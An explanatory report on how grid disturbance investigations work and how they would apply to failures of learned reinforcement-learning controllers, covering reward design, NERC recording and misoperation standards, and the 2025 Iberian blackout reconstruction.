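# Investigating failures of learned controllers in electric power operations

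## How grids are controlled and what a learned controller does

In a disturbance investigation, engineers find out why an electric power grid did not behave as planned. A disturbance is an unplanned event that upsets the grid's voltage, frequency or power flows, or disconnects equipment or customers. Investigators align recordings from many devices, decide which devices acted wrongly, assign causes and order repairs. These methods were developed for devices whose logic one engineer wrote down and another can read. A learned controller has a mapping from measurements to actions that is fitted by training on data, and nobody writes that mapping out. Research groups have built such controllers for grid work since the late 2010s, mostly in simulation. When a learned controller may have contributed to a disturbance, how much of the established practice still works depends first on what the controller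 does and where it sits in the grid.

### Voltage, frequency and two kinds of power

A grid carries alternating current. Voltage, the electrical pressure that drives the current, swings from positive to negative and back 60 times a second in North America and 50 times a second in Europe and China. This rate is called the frequency. Engineers usually state voltage "per unit", as a fraction of its nominal value, so 1.05 per unit on a 345-kilovolt line is about 362 kilovolts.

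Frequency is nearly the same everywhere on a connected grid, and it tracks the balance between generation and consumption. Wires store almost no energy, so when customers draw more power than generators produce, the shortfall comes from the kinetic energy of the spinning generators. The generators slow down, and the frequency falls.

Voltage is more local and depends heavily on reactive power. Active power, measured in megawatts, turns motors and heats rooms. Reactive power, measured in megavars, moves back and forth between sources and the electric and magnetic fields of equipment, delivering no net energy. For a single phase with voltage V and current I, where the current lags the voltage by an angle φ, active power is P = VI cos φ and reactive power is Q = VI sin φ. A reactor, which is a large coil, absorbs reactive power and lowers the nearby voltage, while a capacitor supplies reactive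 power and raises it. Reactive power is hard to transmit over long distances, so operators have to correct a voltage problem close to where it arises.

### Milliseconds, seconds, minutes

Protection works fastest. A short circuit can wreck equipment in a fraction of a second, so relays measure electrical quantities continuously and order a circuit breaker to open when the measurements indicate a fault. Relay and breaker together typically finish within about a tenth of a second. (A protection system's failure to operate as intended is a misoperation, a term with its own rules.)

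Automatic control works over seconds. Governors on turbines raise or lower output as frequency drifts, and voltage regulators adjust the magnetic field of each generator. Automatic generation control, a central program, runs above them and dispatches generating units to hold the system frequency and the scheduled exchanges with neighbouring grids. These are control functions because they regulate or switch equipment in operation, whereas protection disconnects equipment because of a fault. Some grids also have remedial action schemes, which trip a generator, drop load or switch a line when a condition on a prepared list occurs.

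Control-room decisions take minutes or longer. *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021), a study from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, describes the tools operators rely on. SCADA, a telemetry and remote-control system, lets them monitor and operate equipment. A state estimator fills gaps in the measurements, and a contingency program computes what would happen if a given element failed. A major disturbance can set off hundreds or thousands of alarms at once. The study also lists operators' requirements for any new tool, including the ability to take manual control when the tool malfunctions.

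The learned controllers described below belong to automatic control or to the control room. None of them replaces a relay.

### The parts of a learned controller

In *Rethink AI-based Power Grid Control*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2020) built a voltage controller using 10,433 snapshots of the grid in Jiangsu province. The snapshots were taken from the control centre of State Grid, China's largest grid company, between January and March 2020.

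The observation is the set of numbers the controller receives. In the Jiangsu case, it could include the voltage and phase angle at each bus (a connection point in the network), the flow on each line, and the active and reactive output of each generator. The full state had 1,442 numbers. An observation can differ from the true state of the grid because sensors drift and messages arrive late.

The action is what the controller may change, which here is one voltage set point for each power plant, anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1 per unit. The policy, here a neural network, maps each observation to an action.

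Training requires a simulator because operators don't let an untrained policy experiment on a live grid. Zhou and colleagues used a power flow solver, a program that computes voltages and power flows from a given set of generators, loads and set points. The policy proposes an action, the solver returns the resulting state, and a reward function scores that state. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy over many rounds to make high-scoring actions more likely.

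The reward is where the engineers' intentions enter. While any limit remained violated, Zhou and colleagues scored a state, in one of their two designs, as

−0.1 × Σ max(S − L, 0)² − 1000 × Σ max((V − V_min)(V − V_max), 0)

The first sum runs over lines, with flow S and limit L. The second runs over buses, and its product is positive only when the voltage V lies outside its limits. If those limits are 0.95 and 1.05, a bus at 1.06 per unit incurs a penalty of 1.1 points, while a line ten units over its limit incurs a penalty of 10. The formula therefore sets how heavily overloads count relative to voltage violations, a weighting that may not appear in any operating manual.

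A state with no violations earned a fixed bonus. With a bonus of zero, training never settled on a good policy. With a bonus of 1, it took 3,400 steps to reach one, and with 80 or more, about 900. The researchers then found that they could drop the reward altogether. They let a random policy try actions until it had collected about 20,000 that cleared every violation in one step, then trained a network to imitate those. An investigator who asks only for the reward function of such a controller will find none, because the selection of examples shaped its behavior instead.

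The imitation policy cleared 979 of 1,000 test cases, each in a single step. Random trial and error, given up to 1,000 attempts per case, cleared 987, taking about 12 steps on average. So some of the cases the policy failed could have been solved with the actions available to it. The test and training cases were split at random from the same three winter months, so the results don't show how the policy would perform in other seasons.

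The last part is the safety layer, conventional code that checks, changes or blocks the policy's proposed action before it reaches equipment. A simple version can clip a set point to its permitted range. A stricter one runs a power flow calculation on the proposed action and rejects it if any line would overload. The distinction between policy and safety layer matters after an event because the command that reached the breaker or generator may not be the one the policy proposed.

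By contrast, a fixed rule might be "switch in a reactor when the voltage stays above 1.05 per unit for ten seconds". An investigator who has the voltage recording and the settings can work out whether and when the reactor should have switched, because the rule has only one input, one threshold and one delay. The learned policy has perhaps a thousand inputs and no identifiable threshold. The figure 1.05 may well have been used in training as a limit inside the reward, but the finished network holds only weights, which do not guarantee that its actions will respect the limit.

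### Three jobs for which researchers have built them

Researchers have worked most on voltage control. In *Grid Mind*, Shi and Wang (2019) presented a system for autonomous dispatch and control to the US energy regulator FERC and demonstrated voltage control. They worked at GEIRI North America, State Grid's research institute in California. In *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) raised the questions that a system operator would ask. Several of them were from ISO New England, which runs the grid in six US states.

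One of those questions was whether a policy trained on an inaccurate model of the grid would still work. They trained policies on models in which the impedance of every line, its opposition to current, was off by up to 20 percent in either direction, then tested them on accurate models. The policies still corrected the voltages, though errors in the model could increase the energy lost in the lines. They also trained a policy on a simplified version of ISO New England's network model, with about 1,200 buses, under 20 selected outages of one or two elements. Across 5,000 test scenarios with ten outages absent from its training, the policy cleared every voltage violation in one step.

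That is a strong result for a simulation, but "real-world" in the paper's title refers only to the operator's network model. The policy was never run on the live grid, and none of the experiments corrupted the measurements themselves. The researchers call practical deployment "nascent".

In another experiment, the researchers gave a policy control of 17 tap-changing transformers, whose mechanical switches wear with use. When the reward counted only voltage, the policy moved all 17 in 2,605 of 10,000 test cases. It made fewer movements once they added a bonus for each transformer left alone. An engineer diagnosing worn switches under the first version would find that the controller had followed its reward, which didn't account for wear.

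**Emergency load shedding** means deliberately disconnecting some customers so that the rest keep their supply. Conventional schemes use fixed thresholds. If the voltage at a substation stays below a set level for a set time, a relay disconnects a set block of load. But after a short circuit, stalled air-conditioner motors can hold the voltage down for many seconds, and the amount of load worth disconnecting depends on where the motors are and how many have stalled. A learned controller for this job typically observes recent voltages across an area and chooses, several times a second, how much load to disconnect and where. An operator could not approve each step at that speed, so the controller has to act without approval. Its reward weighs voltage recovery against the customers cut off. Cassiadoro and colleagues list a PNNL project of this kind, HADREC, whose full name includes "real-time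 emergency control" and refers to deep reinforcement learning.

**Rerouting power by switching substations** is the third job. A substation connects lines, generators and loads, often through two heavy conductors called busbars. Moving a line from one busbar to the other changes the paths open to the current, which can relieve an overloaded line elsewhere and uses no fuel. Choosing what to switch is difficult because a substation with N connected elements has up to 2^N arrangements, and the effects can appear far away.

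RTE, the French transmission operator, turned this problem into a series of public contests called "Learning to Run a Power Network" and developed a simulator for them, Grid2Op. *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Fabrizio, Losapio and colleagues, 2025) uses Grid2Op to train a controller on a very small grid of 14 substations and 20 lines. The simulation advances in five-minute steps for up to 28 days, permits a change at one substation per step, and disconnects any line whose flow exceeds a threshold. Controllers are judged by how long the grid runs before a blackout. With no action taken, which is a weak baseline, the grid ran for an average of 998 steps on the validation set. With a version of the learned controller that lacked one refinement of its reward, it ran for 5,667.

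The controller's design is more interesting to an investigator than its score. Fabrizio and colleagues built it from 21 policies, one for each of the 20 lines and a manager that chooses which line policy acts. The line policies share a network that summarises conditions in the neighbourhood. A bad switching action could therefore start with the manager's choice, the line policy's choice or the shared summary.

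### What is in use in 2026

Machine learning is now common in grid operations where it only provides information. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes tools that the Texas grid operator has deployed to forecast the charge held in batteries and the demand of large flexible customers, from two hours to a week ahead. ERCOT was also developing a tool to detect anomalous market prices. The document lists recommendations to operators during emergencies only as a potential use.

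PJM, which runs the largest grid in the United States, has been similarly cautious. Its paper *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that AI's potential "will not be fully realized overnight" and lists five needs that must be met first. CIGRE's working group on *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 109 participants internationally, 58 of them system operators, but the survey dates from 2022 and 2023 and is best read as a record of that period. The group then chose five mature or sought-after uses to study, including renewable forecasting, alarm management and congestion relief. DISTRIBUTECH's *Here, at last* (2026), which announced a conference session on California's grid operator, still described market-ready applications as limited to "low-hanging fruit" such as chatbots, although its title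 proclaimed that AI had broken into grid operations there.

The next step up is advice to operators. The best-documented case is a tool that TenneT, the Dutch transmission operator, uses to recommend substation switching for the following day. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues explain how it works in *GridOptions Tool*. The program computes flows for every permitted arrangement of nine substations, filters the results, and finds good sequences for the day with a shortest-path algorithm. It narrows these to about 20 or 30 plans, checks them with the same power flow software that operators use, and displays them for the operator to choose from. Simple plans often cut the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20 percent.

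This method uses search and optimisation rather than a learned policy, although TenneT's researchers call it artificial intelligence. For the first deployment, TenneT took the more cautious approach of giving operators a fixed shortlist of plans, to be revised perhaps once a month, because a new set of unfamiliar plans every evening would have overwhelmed them and the full calculation took too long. A case study by LF Energy (2026) now lists "ML-driven topology optimisation" among TenneT's measures. This could mean that machine learning proposes the switching, or only that it speeds up the calculations, which Viebahn and colleagues had named as a future use.

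Britain's system operator, NESO, counted 13 transmission operators in Europe, Asia and the United States with partly operational tools for optimising network layout. Most of them need a support team to run the simulations and then advise the operators. Researchers at the National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR, formerly NREL) are training fast statistical models that approximate slow grid simulations, partly to support decisions in near real time. NLR's *Generative Artificial Intelligence for the Power Grid* keeps human review in the process.

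The public record does not confirm that any learned controller has acted on a live transmission grid without human approval. Zhou and colleagues tested their policy on archived snapshots and report no live use. State Grid's published work leaves open whether such a policy has ever changed a set point on the live grid without a dispatcher's consent. RTE's contests ran in simulation, and there is no known first-hand account from RTE, TenneT, PJM or ERCOT of a learned policy that switches or regulates transmission equipment by itself. The US laboratories' public work on such controllers is research. This lack of reports is only weak evidence that no such controller is in use, because a company that ran one would have commercial and security reasons not to disclose it. Still, planning for failures of learned controllers in 2026 mostly means planning for systems that operators have not publicly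 confirmed having.

The effect of an error depends on how much autonomy the controller has. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a talk at Texas RE, one of the regional bodies that oversee grid reliability, Dziho (2026) demonstrated a small model that flags buses at risk of bad voltage. It missed 5 of the 21 at-risk buses. An operator with other instruments could still notice the problem at a missed bus, but if the model triggered a capacitor bank, the bank would not be triggered when the model missed a bus.

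The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's reliability standards, addressed the subject in a November 2024 white paper, together with an industry survey. NERC found that AI was already present in real-time operations and said that the human operator should have the final say. Since then, its most visible AI-related work has concerned data centres as electricity customers. *NERC Large Load Actions* (Lauby, 2026) gives a timeline that begins with a July 2024 disturbance in which data-centre load dropped off the grid, and continues through a task force, an incident review and a formal alert to the industry. In November 2026, NERC sent FERC a proposal on reliability requirements for computing loads (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

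The closest later statement about AI in the control room from NERC and its associated organizations is Dziho's talk of March 2026. Texas RE rates AI a moderate risk. Dziho calls it a tool that does not replace engineers or operators, and he asks for human review of its recommendations. He also advises companies to fit AI into NERC's existing standards. A learned controller adopted on that advice would be subject to rules written with relays and readable logic in mind.

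## Reconstructing a disturbance from time-stamped records

The physical evidence of a disturbance, such as the voltage just before a trip, disappears within seconds, before an engineer can reach the substation. Investigators therefore work from recorded files. These files come from devices that belong to different companies, run at different speeds and have clocks that are not exactly synchronized. NERC wrote the modern version of its standard for recording equipment, PRC-002, partly to carry out two recommendations of the task force that investigated the August 2003 blackout in the United States and Canada.

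### What each record contains

The simplest record is the sequence-of-events log. A device in the substation writes one line each time a contact changes state, for example when a breaker opens at 14:03:07.412. An investigator can use a set of these logs to list what switched and when. The breaker entries contain no voltages or currents, so they give no direct evidence of why a breaker opened.

A fault recorder stores the waveform itself, with many samples in each cycle of the alternating current, so an engineer can see a short circuit begin, read the size of the current and count the cycles until the breaker interrupted it. But the recorder saves a file only when a trigger condition occurs, and the file often covers no more than a second or two. A voltage that rises slowly over ten minutes may never set off the trigger.

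Phasor measurement units (PMUs) continuously compute the size and phase angle of voltages and currents, typically 30 to 60 times a second, and stamp each result with the time from a satellite clock. Engineers can compare the angles at distant substations, which makes PMU data the best evidence of swings that spread across a grid. The weakness is that each value is calculated over a short stretch of waveform. If a unit uses four cycles at 50 Hz, or 80 milliseconds, and stamps the result at the middle, the value stamped at the instant of a trip includes 40 milliseconds of waveform from after the trip.

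The SCADA data that control-centre operators work from covers far more equipment but usually refreshes each reading only every few seconds, so a chain of trips lasting a second and a half can fall entirely between two readings. In some systems, the time stamp records when the message arrived rather than when the measurement was taken.

Operator logs and recorded telephone calls are the best evidence of what people believed and intended. They can also explain switching that would otherwise look like a malfunction. For example, a line that opened with no fault on it may have opened on a dispatcher's order. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), from the US research institute EPRI, drew on audio of calls between control rooms. It reports more than one hundred manual switching actions affecting voltage on the morning of the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. People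 tend to note times to the minute, often after the event, so their logs seldom show the order of events that happened within a second of each other.

### What the North American standards require

Two NERC standards set minimum requirements for these recordings. PRC-002-5 covers transmission equipment and conventional generators. Its text appears in the Coordonnateur de la fiabilité's *Normes de fiabilité et leur annexe Québec* (2026), a filing with Québec's energy regulator. PRC-028-1, *Disturbance Monitoring and Reporting Requirements for Inverter-Based Resources*, covers wind farms, solar plants and other generators that connect through inverters, which convert direct current to alternating current.

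| Minimum requirement | PRC-002-5 | PRC-028-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Event log | Breaker positions | Breaker positions, plus fault codes, alarms and operating mode of inverter units |
| Waveform sampling | 16 samples per cycle | 64 samples per cycle |
| Waveform length | 30 cycles (half a second), or a shorter set of key cycles | 2 seconds |
| Continuous recording | 30 values per second | 60 values per second |
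| Clock accuracy | ±2 ms | ±1 ms, but ±100 ms for inverter units |
| Data retrievable for | 10 days | 20 days |
| Delivery after a request | 30 days | 15 days |

The newer standard is stricter on almost every line. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard PRC-028-1* (2024) explains that reports on several earlier disturbances, including Blue Cut Fire, Canyon 2 Fire and Odessa, had found a need for recorders at wind and solar plants. PRC-028-1 took effect on April 1, 2025, with phased compliance dates, according to Ianni's *PRC-028 & PRC-029 IPs and Data Submittals*. In Québec both standards took effect on July 1, 2026, as the Régie de l'énergie's *Information on standards coming into effect or being withdrawn* (2026) had announced.

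Both standards require recorders at only some locations. Under PRC-002, transmission owners use a method in the standard to choose which substations need event logs and waveforms. The regional reliability coordinator chooses the locations for continuous recording because it has the best wide-area view, according to NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard PRC-002-5* (2023). Its selection must include generating units of 500 megavolt-amperes or more and at least one piece of equipment for every 3,000 MW of peak demand. PRC-028 excludes plants below 20 megavolt-amperes unless they count as part of the bulk system on other grounds.

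PRC-028 requires wind and solar plants to record waveforms at the main transformer, the feeder lines and any dynamic voltage-support equipment, but not at the individual inverters, where a trip may start. Patel (2024) points out this gap in *Disturbance Monitoring Requirements in IEEE 2800-2022 and NERC Reliability Std PRC-028*, a comparison for EPRI, and notes that PRC-028 does not require SCADA data, although the engineering standard IEEE 2800 does. Inverters that entered service before PRC-028 took effect need to record fault codes only if they are capable of it.

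PRC-002 requires a fault recorder to start on excessive neutral current, and on either low voltage or excessive phase current. Unlike PRC-028, it does not require a trigger for high voltage. A conventional substation could therefore comply with PRC-002 and save no waveform during a voltage rise like the one in the Iberian case, leaving investigators with only the coarser continuous recording.

PRC-002 also sets a short retention period of ten days, including the day of recording, so a company that receives its first request on day eleven may have no data left to send and still comply. If a recorder breaks, the owner has 90 days from discovering the failure to restore the recorder or submit a plan for doing so.

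### From files to a sequence of events

Investigators want to copy files before the recorders overwrite them, but the people who could send those files are busy restoring supply. NERC's *Blackout and Disturbance Response Procedures* (2014) describes minimising interference with operators at this stage as critical. NERC also determines early whether the event may involve physical or cyber security, and communicates with government agencies accordingly.

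Engineers next correct for clock errors. A short circuit lowers the voltage over a wide area almost at once, because the disturbance travels at close to the speed of light, about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If two fault recorders 100 kilometres apart show the start of the same dip 50 milliseconds apart, at least one clock is wrong, and engineers can shift that recorder's file until the dips line up. A breaker log has no waveform to match, but its entry for an opening breaker should agree with the time when a fault recorder shows the current in that line falling to zero.

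A clock error of 50 milliseconds can reverse the apparent order of events. Suppose a line trips at 12:00:00.100. Power shifts to other routes, the voltage at a nearby plant jumps, and the plant trips 30 milliseconds later, at 12:00:00.130. The plant's clock is right, but the line's recorder runs 50 milliseconds fast and stamps the line trip 12:00:00.150. The merged list then shows the plant tripping 20 milliseconds before the line. Engineers who trust that list will look for a defect in the plant and treat the line trip as a consequence of the plant trip.

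In general, if two clocks may be wrong by up to e₁ and e₂, the order of two recorded times t₁ and t₂ is certain only when

|t₁ − t₂| > e₁ + e₂

The gap has to exceed 4 milliseconds for two recorders that meet PRC-002, and 200 milliseconds for two inverter units under PRC-028. At 60 Hz, 200 milliseconds is 12 cycles, which is long enough for several protection systems to act.

The corrected list of events may still be wrong, so engineers test it by simulating the disturbance. They set up a computer model of the grid with the conditions just before the first event, apply the listed trips at the listed times, and calculate the resulting voltages, flows and frequency. They then compare the results with the measurements. Where the two differ, the list may lack an event or contain a wrong time, or the model may misrepresent some piece of equipment. The engineers correct what they think is wrong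 and run the simulation again.

Frequency gives a quick check on whether the list is complete. When ΔP megawatts of generation disappear, the frequency at first falls at the rate

df/dt = ΔP × f₀ / (2E)

where f₀ is the nominal frequency and E is the kinetic energy stored in the spinning machines. In a 50 Hz grid that stores 100,000 megawatt-seconds, a loss of 1,000 MW makes the frequency fall by 0.25 Hz per second. If the recordings show 0.3 Hz per second, about 1,200 MW has gone, and the list is 200 MW short. The calculation gives neither the location of the missing 200 MW nor the reason for its loss. Several different lists may also fit the same frequency curve, so a good match between simulation and measurement supports a sequence without proving it.

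### The reporting process and its categories

In North America this technical work usually takes place inside a procedure with six steps, which NERC and its regional bodies run together with the company concerned. The company first notifies the authorities, through a NERC reporting standard or a federal form. Texas RE's *Reliability 201* then lists the steps:

1. The company and the regional body categorise the event.
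2. They coordinate the analysis.
3. The company writes a Brief Report.
4. If the event warrants it, a full Event Analysis Report follows.
5. Lessons learned go out to the industry where appropriate.
6. The process closes, and the coding of causes begins.

Under version 4.0 of NERC's *ERO Event Analysis Process* (2019), the company recommends the initial category. Each category has a number, which rises with severity from 1 to 5, and a letter. Category 1a, for instance, covers an unexpected outage of three or more facilities in a common disturbance, while category 5 covers the loss of 10,000 MW or more of load or generation. NERC acknowledges that the list does not cover every possible event. For the more significant events, the company, NERC and the regional body carry out a root cause analysis and assign cause codes, according to MRO's *Event Analysis*.

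NERC's *Brief Report Template* asks for the local date, time and time zone, then for a short account of what happened, when and where, without describing causes. European rules separate fact from explanation more firmly. After the Iberian blackout, ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, set up an expert panel. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) describes the panel's two phases of work. The panel's factual report of October 2025 gave the sequence of events, and its final report of March 20, 2026 added root causes and recommendations. The separation gives operators and plant owners a chance to dispute the times before anyone bases an explanation on them.

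Europe's Incident Classification Scale puts a blackout at its highest level, scale 3, but counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds. The voltage in Spain stayed above 1.1 per unit for 16 seconds, according to a passage of the final report reproduced in the blog post *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026). So under the official criteria, the first blackout of its kind in Europe to result from high voltage did not include a voltage violation in Spain.

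### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

The blackout of 28 April 2025 cut power to all of mainland Spain and Portugal at 12:33 local time. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), the panel's briefing on its findings, gives the final sequence. The right-hand column lists the causes known when the factual report appeared, as described in Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* (2025).

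| Time | Event | Generation lost | Immediate cause known in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Transformer serving wind and solar plants trips in Granada | 355 MW | Overvoltage protection |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants trip at two substations in Badajoz | 727 MW | Unknown |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants trip in Segovia, Huelva, Badajoz, Sevilla and Cáceres | 928 MW | Overvoltage protection for some, unknown for most |
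| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe | Further losses | Cascade of overvoltage trips |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France and Morocco are out | Further losses | Protection against low frequency (Morocco) and loss of synchronism (France) |

The three groups of trips total 2,010 MW. Some of the plants had been holding the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, and each disconnection pushed it higher for those that remained. Automatic load shedding then started as the frequency fell, but it could not stop a collapse caused by excess voltage. The final report attributes the event to a combination of factors.

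The record is uncertain even before the first row of the table. Between 12:32:00 and 12:32:57, 208 MW of small wind and solar generation dropped out, and the load on local distribution networks rose by about 317 MW. Rooftop solar panels may have disconnected, customers may have used more power, or both. Measurements from the transmission side can't distinguish between these possibilities, because each increases the power flowing into the local networks. If all 317 MW is counted as lost generation, the total loss by 12:33:18 is about 2,535 MW.

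The panel could list about 930 MW of lost generation for the trips around 12:33:17, but the change in frequency implied a loss of more than 1,100 MW. The panel therefore had no record it could assign to a plant for perhaps 170 MW or more of the loss.

A small measurement error could change the conclusions drawn about the trips in Badajoz. When the first of the two substations lost its connecting line, at 12:33:16.460, PMU data put the voltage at 435.4 kV, just above Spain's upper limit of 435 kV. The panel warned that this value might already include the effect of the trip, because of the way PMUs calculate and time-stamp their results. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025), a presentation of the factual report, gives the last SCADA readings as 434.0 kV on the connecting line's equipment and about 430 kV on the busbars. These are below the limit, but they may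 be seconds old. The available readings therefore do not establish whether the grid was still within its permitted voltage range when the plants disconnected.

The panel had a large amount of data but lacked particular files. heise online's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations* reports that the factual report drew on more than 300 gigabytes. According to the final report's summary, quoted in ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring*, transmission operators in Portugal and France delivered their data on time, but data from third parties in Spain was harder to collect. Gouverneur attributes the difficulty to distribution and generating companies.

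WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026) quotes the two passages of the final report most relevant to this method. After ten months of work, the official 49-member panel could not identify why some generating units tripped before the blackout "due to missing or no fault recordings". The owners all told the panel that they had no such data. The panel also says that the exact order of many events is hard to determine because "not all data is time-synchronised with sufficient accuracy", and that its table of events may omit some trips.

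EPRI carried out a separate review using PMU data that Iberdrola provided from 74 points in the Spanish grid. The review lists independence and unrestricted access to evidence among the prerequisites of an effective investigation. Iberdrola and Endesa paid for the review, and both own power plants in Spain and have an interest in how the event is explained, so its emphasis on weak voltage control by the grid should be read with some caution. What happened to the official panel still supports the review's point about access to evidence.

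Rules like PRC-028 would have closed part of the gap by requiring larger wind and solar plants to save waveforms when voltage was high and newer inverters to log their fault codes. But the rooftop panels behind the ambiguous 317 MW would have been exempt. Even with inverter clocks accurate only to within ±100 milliseconds, as the rules allow, investigators could have told which of the two Badajoz trips came first, because they were 360 milliseconds apart. That accuracy would have been too loose to order many of the trips that followed, when plants in five provinces disconnected within about a second.

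### Why a device acted

The trip in Granada came from overvoltage protection acting on the transformer's nominal 220 kV side. The 400 kV transmission side stood at only 417.9 kV, well under the limit, but EPRI notes that fast voltage changes there led to overvoltage on the 220 kV side. To accept this account, an engineer needs to know which voltage the relay measures and how it uses that measurement.

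A simple overvoltage relay trips when the voltage V has stayed above the setting V_set for a time T. Investigators can use this rule to predict a trip from the voltage, or to fill gaps in the measurements by inferring the voltage from a trip. If the relay was working correctly and tripped on this function, V must have exceeded V_set for at least T, even if no recorder saved it. Investigators could not make this inference in Badajoz, because several protective functions can open the same breaker, and without a fault recording or a relay log nobody could tell which one had.

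The same reasoning applies to a recent case from Puerto Rico. After a generating unit at the Costa Sur plant tripped on July 16, 2026, the frequency fell and relays disconnected customers. The *Motion to Submit Technical Investigation Report* (2026), filed with the island's energy regulator, concludes that these protections activated "exactly as designed". An outsider can check this claim because each relay has a written frequency threshold and delay, which the regulator's engineers can compare with the frequency recording. The check is worth making because the filing also argues that the unit's long outage afterwards had nothing to do with the transmission and distribution system.

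Written settings also helped investigators in Spain. The ENTSO-E panel found that many generators' protection settings diverged from the applicable requirements or did not suit the system's needs. It could find this without a waveform from every plant, because a setting is a number that an engineer can look up and compare with a rule. The fault codes in PRC-028 also depend on written logic. They are useful because the manufacturer named the part of the program that stopped the inverter.

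Reconstructing a disturbance this way assumes that investigators can infer why a device acted from the measurements and the device's known logic. PRC-002 can therefore require only voltages, currents, power flows, frequency and breaker positions, and no data from inside the device, because the settings file supplies the rest of what investigators need. A learned policy such as the Jiangsu voltage controller has no comparable file. An investigator could have every recording that PRC-002 requires, perfectly synchronised, and still be unable to work out from them why the policy chose a particular set point.

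## When an operation counts as a misoperation

Once investigators know the order of events, they have to decide which devices acted wrongly. For protection equipment in North America, NERC's mandatory standard PRC-004-6, *Protection System Misoperation Identification and Correction*, defines what counts as a misoperation and requires owners to check for it. The standard took effect in the United States on April 1, 2021.

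### Six ways for protection to fail

The standard defines a misoperation as the failure of a composite protection system to "operate as intended for protection ...". A protection system consists of relays that respond to electrical quantities and the sensors, communication links, station batteries and trip circuits they depend on. A composite protection system is all the protection for one grid element, such as a line, transformer or generator. The definition includes six categories of misoperation.

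| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to trip, during fault | No operation for a fault the protection is designed for | A short circuit inside a transformer, and its protection does not operate |
| Failure to trip, other than fault | No operation for another abnormal condition it is designed for | A generator loses its magnetic field and stays connected |
| Slow trip, during fault | Operation so late that another element's protection operates too | A relay with too long a delay, so that an adjacent line also trips |
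| Slow trip, other than fault | The same, for an abnormal condition without a fault | Late undervoltage protection, so that a neighbouring element also trips |
| Unnecessary trip, during fault | Operation for a fault on another element | A line trips although another line's protection has properly cleared the fault |
| Unnecessary trip, other than fault | Operation with no fault and no need | A relay breaks down in normal service and opens a line |

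The definition applies to the whole set of protection, not to each part. In one of the standard's examples, two high-speed schemes on a line fail during a fault, but this is not a misoperation because a slower scheme clears the fault and nothing else trips. A learned relay installed beside a conventional one could therefore repeatedly miss faults without causing a misoperation, as long as the conventional relay cleared them in time. But an unnecessary trip by either relay would count as a misoperation.

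Whether an operation counts as a misoperation does not depend on the size of its consequences. The *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025) from ReliabilityFirst, one of NERC's regional bodies, does not analyze effects on the grid because the separate event analysis process covers them.

### From breaker operation to declared cause

The process starts when protection opens a breaker, or when an operator steps in because protection failed to open it. If a breaker opens on March 1, its owner has 120 days, until June 29, to determine whether its own protection components caused a misoperation. NERC expects the owner to use whatever evidence is available, such as relay indications, SCADA data and fault recordings. The owner needs to copy recordings early, because PRC-002 requires them to stay available for only ten days.

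Several companies may own parts of one protection system. If the breaker's owner can't rule out a misoperation and can't trace it to its own components, it must notify the other owners within the same 120 days. They then have until June 29 or 60 days from the notice, whichever is later, to examine their own parts.

Once an owner identifies a cause in its components, it has another 60 days either to write a corrective action plan and evaluate whether the plan applies to its other protection systems, or to declare why it will take no action. The standard also requires the owner to carry out any plan it writes.

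An owner who is unsure may classify the operation as a misoperation and keep looking for the cause, but PRC-004-6 sets no deadline for finding one. In an efficiency review, NERC retired an earlier requirement that the owner take at least one investigative action every two full calendar quarters. If further inquiries are inconclusive, the owner may declare that it found no cause and end the investigation. That option suits a conventional relay that trips once and then passes every test. With a learned relay, it would allow an owner to stop after finding that the network's output was "trip", without learning why the network produced it.

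### Control functions are outside the rule

PRC-004 excludes non-protective functions, even when they run inside a protective relay. Modern relays can perform several jobs. If a relay opens a capacitor bank's breaker to control voltage, the standard doesn't apply, but it would if the same relay opened the breaker in response to a fault.

NERC's *Misoperation Information Data Analysis System Data Reporting Instructions* (2023) tell companies what to report each quarter. The listed exclusions include automatic voltage regulators, generator and turbine controls, the controls of high-voltage direct-current links, control functions in the SCADA systems that control centres use for switching, and remedial action schemes. Operations initiated by control functions "are not Misoperations", whatever their result.

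The instructions took effect on January 1, 2023, and no publicly known later edition changes the list. ReliabilityFirst's October 2025 assessment still covered only protection systems, using data from the same reporting system through 2024.

The definition covers trips but not voltage control for a practical reason. Each trip is a discrete event that an engineer can count and review, while a voltage regulator makes small adjustments all day. But the definition also excludes substation switching and most of the other work for which researchers have trained policies.

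### Three hypothetical failures

If a learned relay on line A trips for a short circuit on line B after line B's own protection has cleared it, the operation is an unnecessary trip during a fault. PRC-004 applies in full if line A belongs to the bulk system, because the standard covers any relay that responds to electrical quantities, whatever method it uses. Engineers can classify the operation without understanding how the learned relay works, using the location of the fault and the boundaries of the relay's zone, which current transformers generally mark.

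The classification would be harder if line B's protection had failed and the fault had persisted, because line A's trip might then have been proper backup. For a conventional relay, engineers compare the trip time with the delay in its settings. A learned relay may have no such setting, so its owner would need a written statement of when it should act as backup.

If a learned voltage controller switches in the wrong reactor, PRC-004 doesn't require anyone to examine the action, because it is a control function. If the voltage then stays high and a solar plant trips, the standard may require the plant's owner to review the overvoltage relay, even though the relay operated correctly. NERC's event analysis process could cover the controller's action, but only if the consequences fit one of its categories, such as the unexpected outage of three or more facilities.

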